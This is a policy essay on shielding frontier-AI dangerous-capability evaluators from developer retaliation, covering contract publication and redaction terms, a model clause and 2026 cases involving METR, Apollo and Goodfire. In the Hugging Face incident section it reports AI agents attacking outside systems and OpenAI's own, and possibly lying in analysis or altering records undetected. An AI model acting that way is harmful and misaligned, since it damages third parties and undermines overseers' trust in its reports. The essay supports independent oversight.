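# Protecting dangerous-capability evaluators from retaliation for unwelcome findings

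## Who tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and how they can be punished

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as a cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. The testers start from a threat, such as a person with some laboratory training who wants to grow a pathogen, and break it down into tasks where a model might help. They then try to get the model's best performance on those tasks, often by giving it extra tools and using a version that does not refuse. In biology, they may also compare people who have the model's help with people who have only the internet. Someone then has to judge whether the results reach a level that the model's developer has agreed to treat as dangerous.

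That judgment can cost the developer a lot of money. Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds and the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. For a biological threshold, these might be tighter security around the model's files and filters that block some biology questions, including those of paying biologists. If the safeguards are not ready, the launch may have to wait. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that under Anthropic's framework, test results go to the company's board and to government, with notice if the model needs stronger protections. It scored the framework only 50% for replication by third parties, because the company promised to publish material from its tests but did not require outsiders to repeat them. Developers write their own thresholds and largely decide for themselves whether the evidence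 meets them, so they can suppress a result as well as dispute it honestly.

The timing makes an unwelcome result even more awkward. Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo is an evaluator and wants earlier access, so it has a stake in this claim. But when access comes that late, the developer has already set a launch date by the time it receives an unwelcome result.

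### Four kinds of evaluator

What an evaluator stands to lose depends on what the developer supplies.

Internal staff see the most, including drafts and failed tests that never reach outsiders. They also depend on the developer for their salary, company shares, access to the model, a reference for their next job and, in some cases, a work visa.

Contracted outsiders work for a separate organisation under an agreement with the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists SecureBio, Accenture and METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. METR's team has begun to receive "employee-like access", which makes its members embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside a developer with access to internal systems and staff. OpenAI has similar pilots. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four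 months inside the company, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay on site. These organisations pay their own staff, but they depend on the developer for access, permission to publish what they learn there, the next agreement and sometimes fees. The developer also decides how much access they get. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access the company's chief executive had pledged two months earlier.

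Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, are publicly funded, and no developer can dismiss their staff. They are vulnerable mainly because they rely on developers for early access to models. In Britain, developers have granted that access under voluntary agreements, so one that disliked the last report can provide its next model later or for fewer days.

Researchers without a contract include academics and independent red-teamers, who attack a model or its safeguards to find failures. They test through ordinary customer accounts, so they see less than other evaluators, but they are the freest to publish because they have signed no confidentiality agreement. They depend on the developer to leave their accounts open and not to enforce terms of service that may forbid their testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists loss of access and legal threats among the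 risks they face.

A developer therefore has something each of these groups needs. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) concludes that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few companies. It also notes that disputes over publication already threaten the independence of the embedded evaluations that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026.

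### What counts as retaliation

Retaliation is harm done to an evaluator because of a finding, or because the evaluator reported it. Ending a contract or closing an account is retaliation if the finding was the reason, even if the developer has the right to do so.

A developer can legitimately dismiss an evaluator who posts its trade secrets or invents data, whatever the tests showed. One way to judge whether discipline is legitimate is to ask whether the developer would have punished the same conduct if the results had been reassuring. The answer is often unclear, because an evaluator can report an unwelcome finding and break a real rule around the same time, and the developer can then use the breach as a pretext, a stated reason that hides the real one. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called mishandling of sensitive information, while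 the researchers blamed their safety work (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

Before evaluators reach a finding, a client can influence the result by narrowing the questions, shortening the schedule or asking for kinder wording. This doesn't require punishing anyone, and it can happen without any intent to change the result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports the concern that the conditions of outside assessment favour fast, quantitative methods over slower investigation of how people use a system.

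Evaluators can censor themselves without the developer doing anything, by guessing which findings would cause trouble and leaving them out. *Evaluation under contract*, a study of British policy research by the LSE GV314 Group, staff and students at the London School of Economics, uses the term "docility" for researchers yielding without pressure from the client. It distinguishes this from "servitude", where the client applies pressure and the researcher gives in, and "resistance", where the researcher does not.

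The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A rule against retaliation can help a tester who has lost a job, but it doesn't help when a contract leaves out a test that might produce unwelcome findings, or when an author deletes such findings before sending the draft.

The table lists the main forms of leverage a developer has over evaluators. Several are ordinary business terms that become retaliation only when the developer uses them because of a finding.

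| Lever | Whom it can reach | Would an outsider notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Internal staff; a developer can also send an embedded evaluator home | Usually, if the person speaks, though the reason stays in dispute |
| Loss of equity (shares or options) | Current and former staff | Rarely |
| Non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids sharing specified information | Internal staff, contracted outsiders, some government institutes | No; the agreement may itself be secret |
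| Redaction, the removal of information before publication | Contracted outsiders, some government institutes | Only if the report marks the cuts |
| Shortened testing | Contracted outsiders, government institutes | Only if the report states the time and access allowed |
| Account ban | Mainly researchers without a contract | Only if the researcher says so |
| Non-renewal | Contracted outsiders; government institutes with voluntary agreements | Hardly ever; it looks like a normal business decision |
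| Lawsuit | Current and former staff, contracted outsiders, researchers without a contract | Yes once it reaches a court; a threatening letter, no |

Retaliation that gets less publicity than dismissals and lawsuits mostly affects outside organisations. Not renewing an evaluator's contract is probably the hardest form to challenge, because the developer had no obligation to renew it. The evaluator may also be unable to find a replacement client, since there are so few frontier developers.

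### What surveys of policy evaluators found

Few figures exist on how often AI developers pressure evaluators. The closest substitute is surveys of people who evaluate public policies and programmes, often for the body that runs them. Pleger, Sager and colleagues (2017), in *Are some countries more prone to pressure evaluators than others?*, compared surveys from four countries and found that the main source of pressure in each was the person who had commissioned the evaluation.

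Morris and Clark (2013) report the American survey in *You Want Me to Do WHAT?*, and the LSE GV314 Group carried out the British one. Stockmann, Meyer and Schenke (2011) carried out the German survey and report it in *Unabhängigkeit von Evaluationen*. Emrich (2014) reprints its detailed answers in *Evaluation zwischen Angebot und Nachfrage*. Pleger and Sager (2016) give the Swiss counts in *Die Beeinflussung in der Evaluationstätigkeit in der Schweiz*.

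| Country | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Over 900 members of the American Evaluation Association, 37% of a random sample | 42% had faced pressure to misrepresent findings |
| United Kingdom | 204 academics with recent government commissions, 57% of those approached | 52% had received a request for at least one substantial change to the findings of a report |
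| Germany | About 170 evaluators per question | About 75% had at some time faced a demand to present results more positively, and 55% a demand to distort content |
| Switzerland | 157 members of the Swiss Evaluation Society, 33% of those approached | 61 of 123 evaluators (50%) had faced pressure |

These numbers can't be used to rank the countries, because the British survey asked about a single report and the others about a whole career, and because a "substantial change" can be a fair correction. Across the surveys, pressure tends to recur. Among evaluators who had experienced it, 70% in the United States and 90% in Switzerland had experienced it more than once.

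The pressure was also usually mild. Swiss evaluators most often complained of being asked to reword individual judgmental sentences. They also described clients who kept changing questionnaires and drafts, caused delays, or remarked on how other evaluators would have done the job. One pointed out that a client who can stop publication has less reason to pressure the author. But *‚Don't tell me cause it hurts'* (Pleger and Sager, 2016) reports that 60% of the Swiss evaluators who had faced pressure had been asked to distort the content of their results.

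The American evaluators believed that pressure had led to actual misrepresentation in 16% of episodes. Of the 89 British academics who answered a question about how they had handled requests for changes, 5% made no changes, 20% did as the department asked and 74% reached a compromise. Many said that they had yielded on cosmetic points but not on substance, and the LSE GV314 Group found no statistically significant link between pressure and a report's support for the policy. The group advises caution because the academics were describing their own integrity. It also found that 50% of reports supported the department's policy when the department had set the research questions, compared with 23% when the academics had set them. Departments may ask tighter questions about better policies, but the gap is a reason to look at who chose the tests as well as who edited the report.

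Clients often do not know that they are applying pressure, according to earlier Swiss research summarised in *Don't you forget about me* (Schmidli, Pleger and Hadorn, 2023). In the paper's own American survey, clients who were dissatisfied with an evaluation made more attempts at potentially harmful influence. This is weak evidence at most, because the survey went to more than 55,000 addresses and produced only 62 usable replies.

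The surveys suggest that pressure on AI evaluators will come mainly from whoever commissions the test, mostly as comments on drafts. The survey percentages don't apply to AI, because people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, and a ministry that wants good publicity is in a different position from a company with a launch date. AI evaluators could be more likely to give in than evaluators who can take their next commission from another ministry, because there are few AI developers, but this is a guess. The headline figures also count pressure to change a result and don't show how often clients punished evaluators who refused.

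### A hypothetical case

A hypothetical evaluator has 20 staff and a budget of $6 million a year. One developer provides 60% of the budget, or $3.6 million, enough to pay for 12 of the staff at average cost. Twelve days before that developer plans to release a new model, the evaluator's biologists find that the model crosses the developer's own biological-weapons threshold. The developer had planned the release assuming that the model would not cross it.

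The evaluator reports the result the same day. The developer could reply that the scoring method is flawed and ask for a second run that cannot finish in twelve days. It could use a right to remove hazardous biological detail to remove the conclusion as well. Or it could thank the evaluator, postpone the launch, and let the contract lapse the following spring, citing cost. A careful reader of the published report might notice the missing conclusion, but hardly anyone outside would connect the lapsed contract with the finding.

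The evaluator's director can foresee all this before telling the developer, and could write "inconclusive" instead. This is why standards-setters care about the 60% even when everyone behaves well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that AEF-1, an early standard for AI evaluations, requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further, saying they should avoid significant commercial ties with the developers they assess. Anthropic likewise says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, a condition this organisation would fail. The organisation's expected loss from reporting depends on how likely the developer is to walk away, which the director has to guess with twelve days left.

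## Writing the evaluation contract: who controls what is published

What the director can publish in those twelve days depends on a contract that both sides signed months earlier, before anyone knew the result. That is the best time to settle publication terms, because the developer cannot yet tell which terms will work against it. After a bad result, every request for permission to publish becomes a negotiation about that result.

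Some developers used to publish outside testers' results themselves. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it reported such findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it issues with a new model. OpenAI therefore judged which findings were relevant. METR and other evaluators now publish their own reports, and the dispute is now over what a developer can remove from them.

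### What evaluators asked for in September 2026

On 18 September 2026, after the heads of several developers had endorsed the idea of embedded evaluators, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They also include staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, who would themselves work under these conditions. The letter sets out five:

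1. Evaluators keep full editorial control, meaning the right to decide what a report concludes and how it says so. Developers do not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. Developers limit the scope of NDAs, allow prompt and unfiltered contact with the board, and accept publication of findings and evidence. They may redact only within a time limit, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety.
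4. Developers do not retaliate against evaluators for choosing reasonable methods, discovering information or drawing unflattering conclusions. This includes protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues after an unwelcome finding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the developer's own senior risk assessors, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

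The protection from retaliation covers methods as well as conclusions, which is useful because a developer that dislikes a result will often attack the method first. But the developer could still argue that the method wasn't "reasonable", and the letter doesn't specify who would settle that dispute.

The signatories cite AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence, as an example of a standard that codifies such conditions. They name Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters and say far more work is needed. METR's adoption shows how much a developer can still control under the standard. The letter cites METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence METR used publicly. This kind of approval rule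 keeps evidence secret until the developer agrees, whereas a redaction rule lets the evaluator publish it unless the developer objects. An evaluator who adopts AEF-1 by name should still specify in writing which rule applies.

### What each clause protects, and how a developer can abuse it

**Editorial control.** A developer needs a chance to correct mistakes before publication, because it knows its own systems and an evaluator who misreads a log can do it real harm. But it can abuse that chance by sending comments until the wording suits it. Publishing the review from both before and after the developer's response is a good defence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argues that the risk from its models is low. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR published its original review beside an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so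 readers can check what changed after the company replied.

The contract should also let the evaluator add questions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as confirming, or adding evidence to, claims about safety. Under OpenAI's 2026 agreement with Apollo Research, for example, Apollo will assess four claims, each worded as a reassurance, such as that training "did not incentivize subversion". An evaluator can refute a claim, but may have no mandate to investigate a danger that none of the claims mentions.

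Developers have good reasons to want a contractual right to redact. An embedded evaluator may see training methods that would be very valuable to a competitor, customers' data, or a working method for bypassing a safeguard. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

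A right to remove "non-public information" is too broad because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so the right covers nearly the whole report. Suppose the biologists in the hypothetical case found that the model told a novice why a culture had failed and how to rescue it. The rescue step is hazardous and should not be published, but disclosing that the model supplied a missing step, and so crossed the threshold, helps no attacker. A well-drafted clause lets the developer remove the step but not the finding that the model supplied it.

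**Time limits.** Lawyers and engineers need time to read a technical draft, but without a deadline they can block publication by never finishing their review. Even an ordinary thirty-day period would be enough to delay the hypothetical finding until well after the launch, without anyone refusing permission to publish. Faster review is possible. METR's staff finished their autumn assessment at Anthropic on 29 October 2026 and published on 5 November, although the two sides may have begun discussing redactions earlier.

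**The evaluator should have the right to say that something is missing.** This usually does a developer little harm, since "we removed two measurements" rarely gives away the measurements, though METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe without revealing the information itself. If the evaluator has to stay silent, readers will take a cut report for a complete one, and the evaluator will in effect be vouching for the developer's selection.

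**Briefing the board or a regulator.** Managers can fairly ask to hear about a problem first and to limit who learns confidential details. But they might also insist that every message go through the team whose launch is at stake. Confidentiality is a poor reason to keep findings from directors, who already owe the company confidentiality and have the power to delay a release. Developers have more to fear from a regulator, because a finding may lead to enforcement and officials can leak it. The contract can address the risk of leaks by naming the authority the evaluator may brief and requiring the evaluator to mark the material confidential, but the prospect of enforcement isn't a legitimate reason for silence.

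**The scope of the NDA.** An NDA can undo every other clause if it is wide enough. It may cover the evaluator's own results, the agreement itself, or the fact that the developer refused a request. The evaluator then has a right to publish conclusions and no right to explain them. Developers need protection for the secrets they hand over, and for those only. (Employees' NDAs raise separate problems, because they also govern what a person can say after leaving.)

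### The terms METR and Apollo accepted

Two sets of terms from 2026 show what developers have been willing to sign. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the terms at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) add details. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms at OpenAI.

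| Term | METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer may remove | Any non-public information, by its own decision | It may request removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator may say about it | That Anthropic used the right, and whether findings depend significantly on what it removed | How removals affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
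| Findings from conversations with staff | The same right of removal | Publishable only if OpenAI formally attests to them or Apollo can establish them independently |
| Limits on access | Anthropic could decline individual requests | Selected models, training checkpoints and records |

Apollo has the better redaction term as written, but "not simply because" is a weak restriction. A developer that wants to remove an embarrassing passage can usually find something confidential in it, so the term will only work if someone checks the stated reason.

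Apollo's rule on conversations is harder to judge. OpenAI has a fair case for it, since an engineer may be mistaken or repeating a rumour, and staff will talk less freely if any remark can appear in a report. Yet some of the most important facts about a safety process are mostly unwritten. For instance, a manager may have told a team to skip a test and left no record. Apollo would then be unable to establish this independently, and OpenAI could decline to attest to it. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers would know that information is missing but not what it is. If OpenAI declines often, the refusals will themselves become evidence, though vague.

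The other OpenAI agreements differ in ways that affect publication. METR will set its own priorities, but only within one training run, the company's largest of its kind. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish findings as the work progresses. Goodfire's arrangement may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to consultancy than to a public check. Mowshowitz also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

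Anthropic announced in October that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The reports METR issued in the following weeks are the best available evidence of how such terms work.

### What Anthropic let METR publish

METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible. It is debatable whether Anthropic found this unwelcome. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like fast progress. But Chan and Huamani (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down.

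Two further conclusions were awkward for Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, found it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early-warning threshold in Anthropic's framework. METR also judged that the public risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. In that report, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

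Anthropic's right covered any non-public information, so it could probably have blocked the comparison between the two versions. Anthropic did not block it, and METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

Anthropic cut the evidence much more heavily, removing more than half of what METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR used its right to disclose the removals and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

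The redactions left a weaker public case. It rests mainly on a company index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, and has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. A sceptic could conclude from those numbers that not much has changed. METR had seen more evidence, but it acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. That makes the redactions a more serious problem, because outside experts might have interpreted the same evidence differently, and the public can't find out whether they would have.

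Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. The redaction terms did not apply because METR had not reached a conclusion that could be redacted. The public knows about the cancelled check only because METR was free to mention it.

METR had criticised Anthropic in print before. In its May review, METR found that the evidence in the company's February risk report did not adequately support the report's conclusion, and pointed out that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one.

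So harsh verdicts can be published, and it is encouraging that Anthropic gave METR deeper access in August, three months after that critical review. On 20 October METR published a further review, covering the August risk report's section on misalignment, the danger that models act against their developer's intentions. But in both the May and the November reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's argument while agreeing that the risk of catastrophe was low at the time. Neither review shows what a developer would do if told shortly before launch that its next model was too dangerous to release. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, yet it noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that needs the developer's fee has more reason to keep quiet.

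### Developers' reasons for redacting, and the replies

Anthropic says it withholds some safety information because malicious actors could use it, and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. It presents evaluators as the remedy, since they can see what the public cannot and then share evidence and reasoned conclusions. It said the November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

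That reason is a serious one, because a report on dangerous acceleration that taught competitors how to accelerate would add to the problem it described. But the best evidence that a company's research is speeding up is what the company has learned about making research faster, which is also what a competitor most wants to know. Biology has the same overlap, because the most convincing proof that a model can help make a weapon is the help it gives. A developer acting in good faith would therefore still tend to remove the most informative evidence, and a reader can't tell whether the developer acted in good faith or was hiding something.

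Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that publishing verdicts without evidence is not enough. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, some weeks before the November report. Cotra considers the science of losing control of AI too young for evaluators to have settled methods, so outsiders need to be able to form their own view. Published evidence also lets them judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra accepts some redaction to protect intellectual property, and notes that METR withheld its prompts and code from a report on a security incident involving OpenAI's models.

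Cotra and Anthropic disagree most directly about competitors. Cotra sees a benefit in other companies learning from published evidence, because they can copy safety practices that work and find out which ones don't. Anthropic worries about what else they would learn. Both can be right, depending on the material. A description of how a monitoring system failed mostly helps safety, while an estimate of algorithmic progress may mostly help a competitor. This is an argument for making the developer justify each removal separately, which it doesn't have to do if the contract gives it a right over all "non-public information".

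Other critics doubt that redaction terms are the main issue. Two months before the November report, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it and some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. The reports that followed show that METR will criticise Anthropic in public, which counts against the suspicion that it is too close to the company. But they don't answer the point about authority, since Anthropic still decided what METR saw and what readers saw.

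Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the redacted material. A sensible compromise would be to share evidence that is too dangerous or too valuable to publish with someone independent of the developer, such as a public authority or a second evaluator. The contract has to permit this in advance.

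### A model publication clause

The following clause combines the letter's conditions with terms that METR and Apollo have obtained, and adds deadlines and a way to settle disputes. A lawyer would need to adapt it to the governing law and fill in the bracketed names.

> 1. The Evaluator alone decides its methods, conclusions and the wording of its report. The Developer may comment on drafts, and the Evaluator may publish the comments.
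> 2. The Developer may remove a specific passage only if publishing it would reveal a trade secret, expose personal or customer data, weaken security, or materially help someone to cause severe harm. It must state its ground for each removal in writing. An unfavourable finding is not a ground for removal.
> 3. The Developer may not remove: (a) the Evaluator's conclusions, including whether a model reached a capability threshold, or the Evaluator's confidence in them; (b) the time, access and model versions the Evaluator received; (c) any test the Developer refused or cancelled; or (d) a general description of what the Developer removed, the ground it gave, and the effect on the conclusions.
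> 4. The Developer has five working days to check a summary limited to the matters in paragraph 3, and twenty to review the full report. The Evaluator may then publish. If a conclusion would point attackers to an unfixed flaw in a released model, the Developer may delay publishing that conclusion once, by up to thirty days.
> 5. If the parties dispute a removal, [independent reviewer] decides within ten working days. The Evaluator may publish the rest in the meantime.
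> 6. If a finding relies on a statement by the Developer's staff, the Developer must confirm, correct or decline to confirm the statement within the review period. The Evaluator may publish which of these it did.
> 7. The Evaluator may at any time give its full findings, including removed passages, in confidence to the Developer's board and to [public authority].
> 8. The Evaluator's duty of confidentiality covers only information that the Developer could remove under paragraph 2. It does not cover this agreement, and nothing here forbids criticism.
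> 9. The Developer may not reduce access, withhold payment, end or decline to renew this agreement, or sue, because of a finding, a reasonable method or a publication that this clause permits. If it takes any of these steps within twelve months of a report, it must give written reasons, which the Evaluator may publish.
> 10. This clause survives the end of the agreement.

Paragraphs 2 and 3 matter most because they separate evidence from conclusions. They give the developer real power over evidence but none over a conclusion that the evaluator can state without revealing the underlying secret. Many of Anthropic's November redactions might still be allowed under paragraph 2, since estimates of algorithmic progress look like trade secrets. But Anthropic would have had to give a ground for each redaction, and METR could have taken the doubtful ones to the reviewer.

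The two deadlines in paragraph 4 exist because of cases like the hypothetical one. If the evaluator sends a summary on the day of the finding, it can publish after five working days, normally a week later and about five days before the launch. The board and the public authority can have the full findings on the first day. A single twenty-day period would have ended after the launch. The thirty-day delay is a concession to developers who need to fix a flaw before it is made public. It applies only to released models, because the public can't exploit a flaw in a model it can't use.

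The independent reviewer should be acceptable to both sides, employed by neither, and technically knowledgeable enough to distinguish trade secrets from findings that are merely embarrassing. Few people fit that description, so the parties should choose a reviewer before they sign the contract. Otherwise, one side could delay publication by disputing the choice.

Paragraph 6 keeps Apollo's protection for careless remarks but sets a deadline for OpenAI's side of it and adds the option of a correction. A developer that says a finding is wrong and provides the record to show it has answered the finding properly. Paragraph 10 prevents a developer from blocking publication by ending the agreement after seeing the draft and then arguing that the right to publish ended with it.

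The protection against retaliation in paragraph 9 is the hardest to enforce, because the evaluator would have to prove that the developer let a contract lapse as punishment. The developer's duty to give reasons at least puts an explanation on record, which others can compare with what the developer does next, such as hiring a more lenient evaluator for the same work.

A small evaluator negotiating with a large developer may not get all ten paragraphs. It should hold out longest for paragraph 3, the right to describe redactions. Without that right, the public has no way of knowing that the other protections failed. A developer will also struggle to call it unreasonable, because METR and Apollo have both obtained versions of it.

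## Keeping access and income from depending on the findings

Paragraph 9 of the model clause forbids a developer to cut access or drop an evaluator because of a finding, but a developer can do serious harm without clearly breaking it. Suppose the hypothetical evaluator publishes its biological result and the developer keeps paying. For the next model, the developer offers eight days of testing instead of fifteen. It supplies only a version with the safeguards switched on, so the biologists measure how often the model refuses rather than its knowledge of biology. An engineer who used to answer questions within the hour now takes days. If the contract promised "reasonable" access, the developer could defend each of these steps as reasonable during a busy launch.

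The developer can also give the next job to an evaluator whose past reports were milder, or offer to buy the current evaluator's firm. An offer isn't a punishment, and the owners may welcome it. But a sale would end the firm's independence, and even the hope of one gives the owners a reason to avoid displeasing the developer.

An evaluator can make some of this pressure visible by recording the days of testing, the model versions, each request and how long the developer took to answer it in every round. A sharp drop in access after a critical report is worth publishing if other evaluators have seen no such drop, but one slow fortnight means little. Transluce has agreed terms with OpenAI that allow much of this. It can request more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its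 conclusions. It can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### Why a lapsed contract proves so little

A lapsed contract looks like an ordinary business decision, and it may be one, due to a smaller budget or a bigger in-house team. An annual contract may also lapse ten months after the report with the unwelcome findings.

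A single lapsed contract proves little about retaliation, because the inference depends on how often contracts lapse anyway. If 5% of evaluation contracts lapse in an ordinary year and 30% lapse after an unwelcome report, then five of every 30 lapses after such reports would have happened anyway. The chance that the finding caused any one of them is therefore 25 in 30, or 83%. If 20% lapse in an ordinary year, the chance falls to one in three. There are too few frontier developers and evaluators to estimate either rate confidently. An evaluator that complains publicly may also alarm its other clients, so some cases will never come to light.

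### Short testing windows and narrow scopes

Complaints in 2025 were mostly about time. In April, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its o3 model, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. It also told the Future of Life Institute that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 (versions saved before the model was finished) as well as the final launch candidates. The short windows limited what testers could find, but they came before testers had any results, so they are evidence of commercial hurry rather than retaliation.

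By late 2026 OpenAI was offering assessors weeks or months of access, and complaints had shifted to its scope. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reported that the company had named four areas and seven principles for outside assessors to follow. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the placements, once they began, were much more restrictive than the promised "employee level" access.

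Apollo Research's plan covered training, testing and internal use, but its head of research, Alex Meinke, soon complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported on 5 December, in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. The announced terms are compatible with both positions, because OpenAI promised access to "selected" models and checkpoints in the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, and "selected" sets no minimum.

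Apollo had published no findings from the placement by then, so this too is a constraint and not a punishment. But it shows how a developer can decide what an agreement means after announcing it. Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo used its right to describe its working conditions publicly.

### Six days to investigate the Hugging Face attack

The best-documented case began in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI allowed two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the first visit ran from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July, and the original plan included no others. OpenAI then invited the team back on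 5 and 6 August and on 15 and 16 August, for a total of six days. METR published its report on 26 August.

The team had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, most of them extremely long. Each of the three investigators would have had to read about 72 a day to cover them all. They gave most of the reading to AI agents instead, and METR reports that these agents made errors the team did not catch for some time. The agents doing the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had lied in their analysis.

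Other gaps came from the agreed scope. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and added one of the seven questions. The team did not examine:

- how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern;
- whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
- the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July;
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

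The team also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too. Even within the agreed scope, METR could not rule out that agents had altered some records without leaving a trace. It never learned why so many agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July. More days on site might have answered some of these questions, but not those outside the agreed scope.

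*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI drew criticism for giving METR too little time and access, and that one of the researchers OpenAI later dismissed says he was the company's technical contact for the investigation. But the order of events doesn't suggest that OpenAI punished METR. When METR's first draft raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, OpenAI invited the team back. When a second draft noted that the data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied about a thousand more transcripts. In November, it announced plans for two more assessments by METR.

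The report contains good evidence that METR restrained itself. METR says in a footnote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and it was candid to publish the footnote. But readers can't know what an investigator without these concerns would have written, and OpenAI benefited from METR's restraint without having to threaten anyone.

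### The offer to buy Goodfire

OpenAI considered buying Goodfire before appointing it as an assessor. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. A companion article, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, describes talks about either an acquisition or a partnership. Mowshowitz writes that Goodfire reportedly turned down the purchase because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of OpenAI's four assessors.

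OpenAI had an ordinary business reason to want Goodfire's technology, and Goodfire evidently kept the work after refusing to sell, so this is not a case of retaliation either. But OpenAI could make another offer, which gives Goodfire's owners a large financial interest in staying on good terms with it. Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, also backs Goodfire, which could bias Goodfire's judgment in the other direction.

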